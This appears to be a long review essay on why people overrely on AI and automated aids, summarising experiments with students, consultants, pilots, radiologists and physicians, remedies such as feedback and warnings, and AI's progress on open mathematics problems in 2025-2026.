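If people judge AI as they judge students, mistakes on easy tasks should put them off more than mistakes on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with real money. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of increasing or decreasing complexity. Depending on the group, the tool failed on the one, three or five simplest diagrams, or on the same number of the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing that a correct diagram would earn them 50 cents.

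More errors led to lower bids, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors. The kind of error hardly affected bids. People bid 23 cents after seeing the tool fail at simple diagrams and 25 cents after seeing it fail at complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161). On a questionnaire, however, people expected AI to be less useful after seeing the tool fail at simple diagrams than after seeing it fail at complex ones (p = 0.036).

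Participants in this study had different evidence from those in the mathematics experiments, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. People who judged ChatGPT from a single problem needed some theory of what the result meant. Anthis and colleagues showed people ten results in order of complexity, with the failures grouped together, and then a summary, so they could learn the pattern directly. The researchers suggest that people do not mind a machine with unhumanlike abilities as long as they can tell where its limits are. Their example is the calculator, which people rely on for sums even though it can't process language.

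On average, participants did not overpay to use the tool, even after seeing it succeed nine times out of ten. Someone who expected it to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would have valued its use at 45, 35 or 25 cents. The average bids were lower in every case, and the gap was largest after the best performance. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill or wanted payment for the effort.

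### Consultants inside and outside the frontier

The participants in the experiments above were mostly members of the public with little at stake. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 consultants at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group, whose performance in the experiment could affect their bonuses. The researchers ran the experiment in 2023 with GPT-4, then the most capable model available. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to write instructions for it.

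About half of the consultants did 18 tasks for developing a new shoe, which the researchers had confirmed GPT-4 could help with. Consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more tasks and worked about 25 per cent faster. Their answers scored an average of 5.7 or 5.9 out of 10, depending on the training they received, compared with 4.4 for consultants without GPT-4. The graders did not use AI.

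The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the materials. The spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed how to read the figures.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time |
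|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 with training | 60% | 26 minutes |

These consultants were good at the task, and using GPT-4 made them worse at it. Training did not help and may have done harm, though the difference between the trained and untrained GPT-4 groups was only marginally significant. Graders who did not know the correct answer also found recommendations written with GPT-4 more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged the advice by how well it was argued would have been less likely to catch the mistake.

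This is strong evidence of overreliance among professionals working in their own field, but weaker evidence that they generalised from success. Different people did the two sets of tasks, so nobody in the experiment saw GPT-4 do well with shoes and then trusted it with brands. The consultants may have had good experiences with it beforehand, or they may have wanted to finish sooner. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have given some consultants the shoe tasks first and compared their advice about brands with that of consultants who went straight to the brand case.

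The consultants were not experts in computing, but Qi and Wang cite a 2025 experiment by the research group METR on people with more technical knowledge. Experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20 per cent faster. They were 19 per cent slower with the tools, yet afterwards they still believed that the tools had saved them time. Their technical knowledge evidently did not protect them from misjudging the benefit. Like the consultants, however, they were judging AI on their usual work and did not have to generalise to a new kind.

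### Whether abilities really go together

Expecting an AI system to be good at several things is a mistake only if its abilities are unrelated. There is reason to think they are often related. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that scores on many academic tests have risen substantially with each generation of models. If newer models are better at both chemistry and law, scores in the two subjects will be correlated across old and new models. Dreyfuss and Raux, however, say it is largely an open question whether AI systems can be ranked consistently across all tasks.

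The trivia experiment can't settle whether people are wrong to expect an AI's abilities to be more closely related than a person's. Kelly and colleagues report that the true correlations between topics were about the same for their AI partners as for their human ones, but this resulted from how they built the AI partners. They ran several language models on the questions and, for each topic, chose the ones whose scores matched the humans'. The AI partner was therefore a composite with a human pattern of strengths, and people's expectations might have been right about most real models but wrong about this composite.

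Even a perfect correlation across models would not mean that any one of them is equally good at everything. These invented scores show why.

| Model | Chemistry | Spelling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% |
| B | 60% | 20% |
| C | 70% | 30% |
| D | 80% | 40% |

The two columns have a correlation of exactly 1, because whichever model is better at chemistry is better at spelling by the same amount. A buyer who picks D for its chemistry therefore also gets the best speller. But the correlation alone doesn't show how well D spells. If the buyer sees 80 per cent in chemistry and expects a similar score in spelling, D will fail in half of the cases where they expected it to succeed.

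A correlation can also depend on which models someone includes. Suppose two old models score 40 and 45 per cent in chemistry and 45 and 40 per cent in spelling, while two new ones score 80 and 85 in chemistry and 85 and 80 in spelling. Across all four models, the correlation between chemistry and spelling scores is about 0.97. Within each pair it is −1, because the model with the higher chemistry score has the lower spelling score. The high figure reflects progress between generations and would mislead someone choosing between the two new models.

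Benchmark scores are also averages, so they do not show where the errors are. ChatGPT's score of 82 per cent in mathematics accurately summarised its ability, and people's overall estimate was accurate too, but they still could not tell which problems it would fail. A person deciding whether to check a particular answer needs to know how well ChatGPT does on that kind of problem, and the correlation between two averages is of little use for this.

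### How far a success spreads

The claim first requires that trust rise after a success, and the mathematics experiment shows that it does, at least within one subject. But a machine's success does not raise trust especially fast. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of correct and incorrect predictions and attributed them to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. Past success raised people's expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human.

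In the trivia experiment, people also trusted AI a great deal before they saw it do anything. This is evidence against the idea that a narrow success creates trust, though participants could have formed it earlier from news reports or their own use of AI. In the mathematics experiment, participants watched short recordings of ChatGPT writing a cover letter and explaining wormholes before they gave their first estimates. The experiment did not compare them with people who had not seen the recordings, so it did not directly test the effect of a demonstration.

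These experiments give the least support to the claim that trust spreads to very different tasks. Most random pairs of questions left people's beliefs unchanged, and people extrapolated most clearly from one mathematics problem to another. None of the experiments plainly warned people about the machine's limits and then measured whether they extrapolated anyway, so they leave almost untested the claim that people do this even when they are aware of those limits. The nearest evidence is that a third of the people who had 60 chances to observe the named chatbot still gave it the problems it was worse at.

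The experiments do support a narrower kind of extrapolation, in which people assume that a machine that succeeds at a task can also do whatever a human with the same success could do. This is the analogy with human thinking that Weizenbaum described. It is a sensible starting point, because people who have one ability tend to have certain others. A person who can translate a Russian sentence about the measurement of angles can almost certainly translate a question, a negative or a letter from a friend. Every translator that the reporters at IBM's 1954 demonstration had met could do all of these.

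## Experiments on accepting machine advice

A person can expect too much of a machine and still check its work. Researchers have tested whether people do check by giving them a machine that sometimes fails, along with other information that would reveal the failure, and counting how often they followed the machine anyway.

### A flight simulator with reliable gauges

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computer aid and people who did it without one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each completed eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point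 on a map. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do, while the other half had only the gauges and the map.

The experimenters told the first group that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and recommended the wrong action for another six. Anyone who looked at the instruments could have handled all twelve correctly.

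| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 | 3.9 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one of the 40 students with the aid followed none of the wrong recommendations, and 23 per cent followed all six. All 40 later recalled that the instruments were accurate, and all but three recalled that the aid was not fully reliable. On average, they estimated that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. This is good evidence for the awareness clause, at least for the acceptance step, because people who thought the aid was wrong quite often still acted on it without looking at a gauge that would have corrected them.

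The unannounced events come closest to the claim's acceptance step. The aid's announcements were an incomplete list of events, and the students often treated the list as complete. The gap between the groups may be slightly exaggerated, since pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing an event.

The bottom row of the table makes the result harder to judge. A student who obeyed the aid and never looked at an instrument could have got 88 events right, more than the students without the aid did. The students who had it averaged 88.7, so they did better than they would have alone but hardly better than if they had obeyed it blindly. Whether that is a good result depends on how serious the twelve failures would have been, since one missed warning in a real cockpit could outweigh many small improvements.

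Students earning course credit had little reason to be careful, but professional pilots have made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs that would accompany a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

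Mosier, Skitka and Heers found a possible reason for this contradiction. When pilots described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signs they had expected but that had not been there. A pilot who wrongly remembers other evidence of a fire can break his own rule without knowing it.

### Experts and instructions

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments up to that time in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Attention is central to their explanation. People monitor an automated system less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick did in the flight simulator, and they may look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. If this is right, a warning before the flight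 does little because it changes what people believe about the aid, but not what they are paying attention to when it fails.

Their conclusion does not mean that expertise is useless. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of scans that the radiologists rated correctly:

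| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to rate the scan correctly, though they still got more than half of these scans wrong.

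The radiologists in this experiment accepted errors after a run of correct suggestions, which fits the claim. But all of them saw the ten correct suggestions first, so nobody can tell whether this early run made a difference. Dratsch and colleagues could have tested this by starting some radiologists on the mixed suggestions.

### Physicians trained to use AI

The most direct test of whether awareness protects people is a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual references.

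The researchers randomly chose 22 of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other 22 received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. The physicians did not have to use the recommendations, but about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), explains the scoring. For each case, a physician listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, picked the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Reviewers awarded points for every part without knowing which group the physician was in.

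| | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. These averages appear to cover all six cases, but only three contained errors, so the drop on those three was probably about twice as large.

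The physicians had spent 20 hours learning to question this kind of advice, yet planted errors still lowered their scores, so general awareness is not enough to prevent overreliance. Because both groups had the training, the trial could not measure how much it helped, and untrained physicians might have done considerably worse.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show how much of the difference between the two groups came from wrong advice misleading one and how much from correct advice helping the other. If the physicians would have scored 73 per cent on their own, the flawed advice would have done no harm on average, and the whole difference would be the benefit of the correct advice the other group received. Some physicians were very probably misled, but the trial does not measure how much the errors lowered their scores compared with working alone.

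In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do before using a chatbot to help with diagnosis. They still did not reliably recognize when it had helped them and when it had done harm. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) reported that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

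### Relying on a source one distrusts

People may also use a machine heavily without thinking highly of it. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for about an hour each. The students compared explanations of electrical engineering problems, some from human experts and some from an AI system, and talked about where they went for help.

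The students trusted teaching staff more than AI but relied on AI more. They avoided asking staff for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. One said they knew that AI "hallucinates and makes mistakes" but could check things privately without being judged. Another said AI was terrible at mathematics but was the only option at two in the morning.

Like the people in the claim, these students relied on the machine despite knowing its limits, but they did not think it could solve everything. They used it because it was available and private. The study is far too small to show how common this is, and the researchers recorded what students said about their habits rather than watching them work. But it does show why heavy use alone is poor evidence that people overestimate a machine. ELIZA's users, who knew it was only a program, may have had similar reasons for talking to it.

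### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how people's reliance on an assistant changes as they see more of its advice. In each of four experiments, participants answered about 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. The questions were hard enough that people did no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

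In the first three experiments, the researchers instructed the assistant, GPT-4.5, to argue for whichever answer they assigned, true or false. Depending on the participant's group, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Those conversations covered two questions the participant had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. The researchers warned participants that the assistant "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically about its advice.

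The first experiment had 123 students, who learned the correct answer after every conversation. The second had 128 students, who never learned the correct answers. In both, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. The third experiment had 420 students, and the researchers assigned feedback at random. Its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, so the assistant had to talk them out of a correct answer.

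The table shows how often the assistant succeeded in the fifth conversation, according to how often it had been right in the first four.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people learned soon after relying on an answer whether it was correct (ground-truth feedback), they became much more wary of an assistant that was always wrong. Without this feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The difference between 38 and 48 per cent, which seems to favour the assistant that misled people, could easily be due to chance.

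The 61 per cent of students who switched in the first experiment had just seen the assistant proved wrong four times in a row. But they had been unsure of the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40 per cent of participants would have switched by chance. In the third experiment, where chance would account for only about 3 per cent, 21 per cent of those given feedback switched to the always-wrong assistant's answer, which was not clearly above chance.

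In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the assistant had any track record, it persuaded people 84 per cent of the time when arguing for a true answer and 57 per cent when arguing for a false one. On questions people were unsure about, it persuaded them about as often with false answers as with true ones. Knowing something about a subject therefore gives some protection against false arguments, but people usually ask for advice on things they do not know.

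In the second experiment, students also had some idea that the always-wrong assistant was unreliable. They rated how often it had said incorrect things at 4.0 on average, on a scale from one to seven, compared with 3.0 for the assistant that was always right. But they followed the two equally often. Like the students in the flight simulator, they could report a weakness in the machine but had not acted on it.

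Part of the assistant's influence came from conversation. Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message stating which answer was correct, with no argument. These messages succeeded 17 per cent of the time on average, compared with 42 per cent for conversations. People who can't judge an answer may judge the explanation instead, and a language model can produce a fluent explanation for either side.

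### Whether success builds reliance

Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments relied heavily on the assistant in the first conversation, although the researchers had expected them to distrust it until it had proved reliable. That expectation resembles the claim that people come to rely on a machine after seeing it succeed. In the first experiment, when participants received feedback, the share who accepted the assistant's argument against their own answer fell over the first four conversations. It fell from 77 to 54 per cent for the assistant that was right half the time, and from 56 to 35 per cent for the one that was always wrong. Without feedback, the share did not change systematically in any group.

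The fourth experiment compared the AI assistant GPT-5 with human advisers. The researchers recruited people online, paired some of them so that one had to persuade the other, and had the rest talk to GPT-5. All 263 people who received advice also received feedback. Across all conversations, GPT-5 persuaded people 83 per cent of the time and humans 65 per cent. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed with the participant, the figures were 83 and 50 per cent. After four conversations in which GPT-5 had been right every time, it persuaded people 90 per cent of the time, not significantly more often than at the start. Jones and colleagues concluded that people mostly begin with high trust and lose it when they see errors.

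This counts against the idea that observed success builds reliance, but other comparisons in the same experiments support it. GPT-5 had mostly argued for true answers in the first conversations, whereas half of the answers in the last conversation were false, so the researchers considered the starting figure too high for a fair comparison. In a fairer comparison, GPT-5's success rose from 74 to 90 per cent after a perfect record, while human advisers' success stayed at about 50 per cent. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the rise was less certain with a different starting figure.

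The difference was larger in the third experiment. Two groups talked to an assistant that was right in all four early conversations, but only one group learned that it had been right. In the fifth conversation, the assistant talked 67 per cent of the informed group out of a correct answer, compared with 38 per cent of the other. Learning that the assistant had been right seems to have made people much easier to mislead. Some of this effect may have come from self-doubt, since they also learned from the feedback that they had been confidently wrong about two of the four questions.

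So people relied on the assistants before seeing them succeed, and probably relied on them more afterward. As in the trivia experiment, their high initial reliance may reflect earlier use of AI. All five conversations concerned the same kind of question, so the experiments do not show whether trust built on one task would carry over to another.

The machine was also unusual, because GPT-4.5 was wrong so consistently only on the researchers' instructions. It could have answered many of these questions correctly. Trusting a capable model on a physics puzzle is reasonable, but without feedback, people have little chance of finding out when the model is wrong.

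### When it makes sense to skip a check

Checking takes effort, so a sensible person will not check everything. A simple rule is to check an answer if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by what an error would cost, is greater than the cost of checking. If *a* is the probability that the answer is right, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a check, the rule is to check when:

(1 − *a*) × *L* > *c*

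Suppose that a user loses 10 units by accepting a wrong answer and 1 unit by checking an answer. A user who believes the machine is 95 per cent accurate expects to lose 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units by skipping the check, so skipping looks right. If the machine is really 70 per cent accurate, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units and the user should check. Checking is the better choice whenever accuracy is below 90 per cent. This user reasons correctly from a false belief, and loses an average of 2 units more per answer than they would by checking.

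The rule assumes that a check catches every error. A user who notices only a quarter of the errors gains 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 units from checking but loses 1, so skipping the check is sensible even if they know that 30 per cent of the answers are wrong. The doctors in the Mongolian hospital that had no cancer specialists may have been in this position with Watson's advice.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, worked out what happens when the person who decides whether to check is not the one who bears most of the cost of an error. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system unchecked, or hand it over and check the result. If the check reveals an error, the worker redoes the task. The probability of success for a task handed to the AI is:

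*p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) × *φ* × *p*_w

Here *p*ₐ is the AI's chance of getting the task right, *p*_w is the worker's, and *φ* is the chance that the worker detects an error. The worker and the employer both gain from success and lose from failure, but the employer has more at stake and cares less about the worker's effort.

The next table applies the model with the values from Huang and colleagues' illustrations, in which the AI is right 65 per cent of the time and the worker 75 per cent. It assumes that doing the task by hand takes the worker 3 units of effort. The first two rows describe a worker who is poor at spotting AI errors, and the last describes one who is good at it and catches about 56 per cent of them.

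| Way of working | Success rate | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| AI without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI with checking | 80% | 3.9 | 8.4 |

Workers with no false beliefs about the AI do best by accepting whatever it produces if they are poor at spotting errors, although the work gets worse and the employer loses. If they are good at spotting errors, they do best by checking, and both they and the employer gain.

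Huang and colleagues also proved that behavior in the model changes abruptly. For a given amount of checking, each additional task handed over is worth the same to the worker, so the best choice is to hand over either everything or nothing. Near the threshold, a tiny difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can therefore determine whether they check carefully or not at all. Real workers are unlikely to calculate so precisely, but the model shows that people can accept output unchecked without any bias. A researcher who observes such acceptance still has to find out how accurate people believed the output was and who would have borne the consequences of a mistake.

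Neither explanation fits the flight simulator experiment very well. The students believed the aid was right only about four times in five, and they could check it by glancing at another part of the same screen. But glancing away took attention from the joystick task, and they had no particular reason to fear an error, so checking may have seemed more burdensome to them than it does to an outsider.

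### Remedies

Several of the researchers who studied physicians in Pakistan went on to test a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families.

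The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or substantial. The result fits the idea, drawn from Kahneman's work, that a reminder at the moment of decision should help. But Qazi and colleagues tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial does not show which of them helped.

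The method requires three more models to assess every case. It also depends on those models detecting the error, which is probably easier when a researcher has planted it than when it is one that language models tend to make. If all three make the same mistake, the physician will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

Showing people a system's limitations before they use it has had weaker effects. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave each of 418 people in Britain one of five introductions to an AI system, then had them judge its predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. One introduction included a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could drastically change the prediction.

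Only this introduction reliably brought people's judgments of individual predictions closer to the system's actual performance. It did not make their overall trust in the system better matched to how good it was. People's judgments also did not improve over the 15 cases, which agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that people learn little from experience without feedback. The set of images people saw mattered more than the introduction they received. The study measured trust and estimates of accuracy, so it does not show whether the demonstration would have changed anyone's decisions.

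A stricter remedy is to make people give their own answer before they see the machine's. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced overreliance and could improve the joint performance of people and AI. However, it takes longer, since people have to do the work that the machine was supposed to save them.

Committing to an answer before seeing a machine's advice can make people more likely to disregard correct advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside AI systems. On one type of question, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores, before giving a final answer. Wrong suggestions misled them only 1.7 per cent of the time, and they missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to benefit from a correct one.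 But when their own answer was wrong and one AI teammate agreed with it, they took the agreement as confirmation and failed to use the correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

When the players and the AI disagreed, using the confidence scores to decide who was right worked about as well as tossing a coin. But explanations that cited specific clues in the question made players more willing to give up a wrong answer. Gor and colleagues had no group that saw the suggestions first, so the low rate of overreliance may have had more to do with the players' knowledge and the pressure of competition than with the order of the steps.

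On the other type of question, the AI systems could answer by themselves, and the team lost points for a wrong answer. The players could silence an AI teammate for the rest of the game. One AI identified a large-headed man in a multi-colored top hat as Willy Wonka with 90 per cent confidence, when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to silence it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by silencing AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on, although 73 per cent of these decisions came later than ideal. These players learned of the AI's mistakes immediately and used the information fairly well.

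Making people feel responsible might also help, but it is difficult to do on purpose. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer mistakes. They may have been more careful people, in which case telling others they are accountable would not have the same result.

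Any remedy that makes people more doubtful can lead them to reject good advice. Medical Economics reports that when AI alone performed better than humans, having a human check its work made the results significantly worse. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

Feedback had the clearest effect of the remedies in these experiments, and users who don't receive any can sometimes get it by checking a random sample of answers. With the costs used earlier, checking 20 answers costs 20 units. If the machine is 95 per cent accurate, it will make about one error in 20, so the checks will prevent about 10 units of harm and leave the user 10 units worse off. If it is 70 per cent accurate, it will make about six errors, so the checks will prevent about 60 units of harm, and the user will learn to keep checking.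 The sample could mislead the user by containing too few errors, but a machine that is 70 per cent accurate would make three or fewer only about one time in nine.

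## Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that the company's language model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems in mathematics. It had actually found papers that already contained the solutions. Over the next 14 months, AI systems solved hundreds of problems that were still open, including the Riemann hypothesis, and most forecasters had underestimated this progress.

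### The Erdős announcement

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed a large number of difficult problems, and many are still unsolved three decades after his death. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, keeps a website that records which of them are open. The false claim about these problems grew over several social media posts, which eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* puts in order:

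1. An early post credited GPT-5 with solving problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago".
2. The mathematician Mark Sellke followed with a longer list: ten problems "listed as open" that GPT-5 had identified, and eleven more on which he thought it had made real headway.
3. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that all of them had been open for decades.

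The first post was accurate, and so was the second if one read it carefully. "Listed as open" describes a problem's status on Bloom's website, whereas "previously unsolved" describes its status in mathematics. Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". Ha (2025) reported in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* that Bloom marks a problem as open when he personally does not know of a paper that solves it. GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted his post, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing.

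GPT-5's output was correct and useful, since the website's own maintainer had missed these papers. It answered whether anyone had published a solution, but did not show whether GPT-5 could find a proof that nobody had written down, although Weil's wording suggested that it could. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, so the mistake was not limited to one manager. They were experts on the machine, and the first post had clearly described what it had done. This is a good example of the acceptance step, though a commercial interest in the news may have made them less careful, as it did at IBM. The maintainer, a specialist who knew what "open" meant on his own site, corrected the mistake within days.

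Some critics then read too much into the correction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called the blunder the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". The episode was good evidence that OpenAI's staff announced results too hastily, but it revealed little about what GPT-5 or its successors could prove, because nobody had reported that the model tried and failed to prove these ten statements.

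### The solutions that followed

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which, it said, nobody had advanced the main result for at least a decade. Each solution had cost less than $2,000 in computing at the company's prices. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

In the next release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 372 results from an unreleased model and reported that it had attempted about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6 per cent of the problems attempted. Hand-picking results made the 1954 translation demonstration misleading, but it does not affect whether a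 proved theorem is true. A mathematician who wants to know whether the model will solve her own problem needs to know about the failures too, and on these figures the model probably won't solve it.

One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one vertical line in the plane, at 1/2. Mathematicians had tried for over a century to prove the much weaker claim that no zeros lie to the right of some line short of 1. OpenAI's model proved this for the line at 7/8. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". Another mathematician, Roman Sauer, was stunned to find a favorite trick of his in the solutions to two unrelated problems.

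On 20 November, about six weeks after the partial result, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often had been resolved in six months. That was more than in the period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a year was four.

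An older estimate shows how unusual this is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years before being settled. At that rate, the chance of settling a given conjecture in six months is 1 − 2^(−0.005), or about 0.35 per cent. The expected number out of 100 conjectures is therefore about 0.35, and the actual number was some 90 times higher. The ratio is rough because the two lists contain different problems, but no plausible correction would make it small.

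djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a machine might do by brute search. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. The machines were therefore proving general statements at least as often as people do.

These results came nearly 60 years after the deadline Herbert Simon set in 1957 for a computer to prove an important new theorem, and only a few years after critics were mocking language models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. Because the models' capabilities are jagged, they can't be judged as a student would be, and their failures at multiplication were poor evidence that they would never do research in mathematics.

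### Forecasters who expected too little

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what had happened by October 2026. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as things they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

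| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with checkable answers | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

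The largest error concerned mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was around 2054, about 28 years too late. Todd had given it a 7 per cent chance by December 2027. In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress of this kind, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

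Todd had a sensible reason for doubt. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems whose answers somebody already knows, as in FrontierMath, and having a new insight. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus would have advised the same caution. Success on the easier task did not guarantee success on the harder one, but in mathematics it turned out to be a good sign, and people who refused to extrapolate were wrong.

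Todd also admits to an arithmetic error. He had treated a rise in a test score from 10 to 12 per cent as equal to a rise from 2 to 4. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 is equivalent to one from 10 to 20. A forecaster who makes this mistake will underestimate the speed of early progress.

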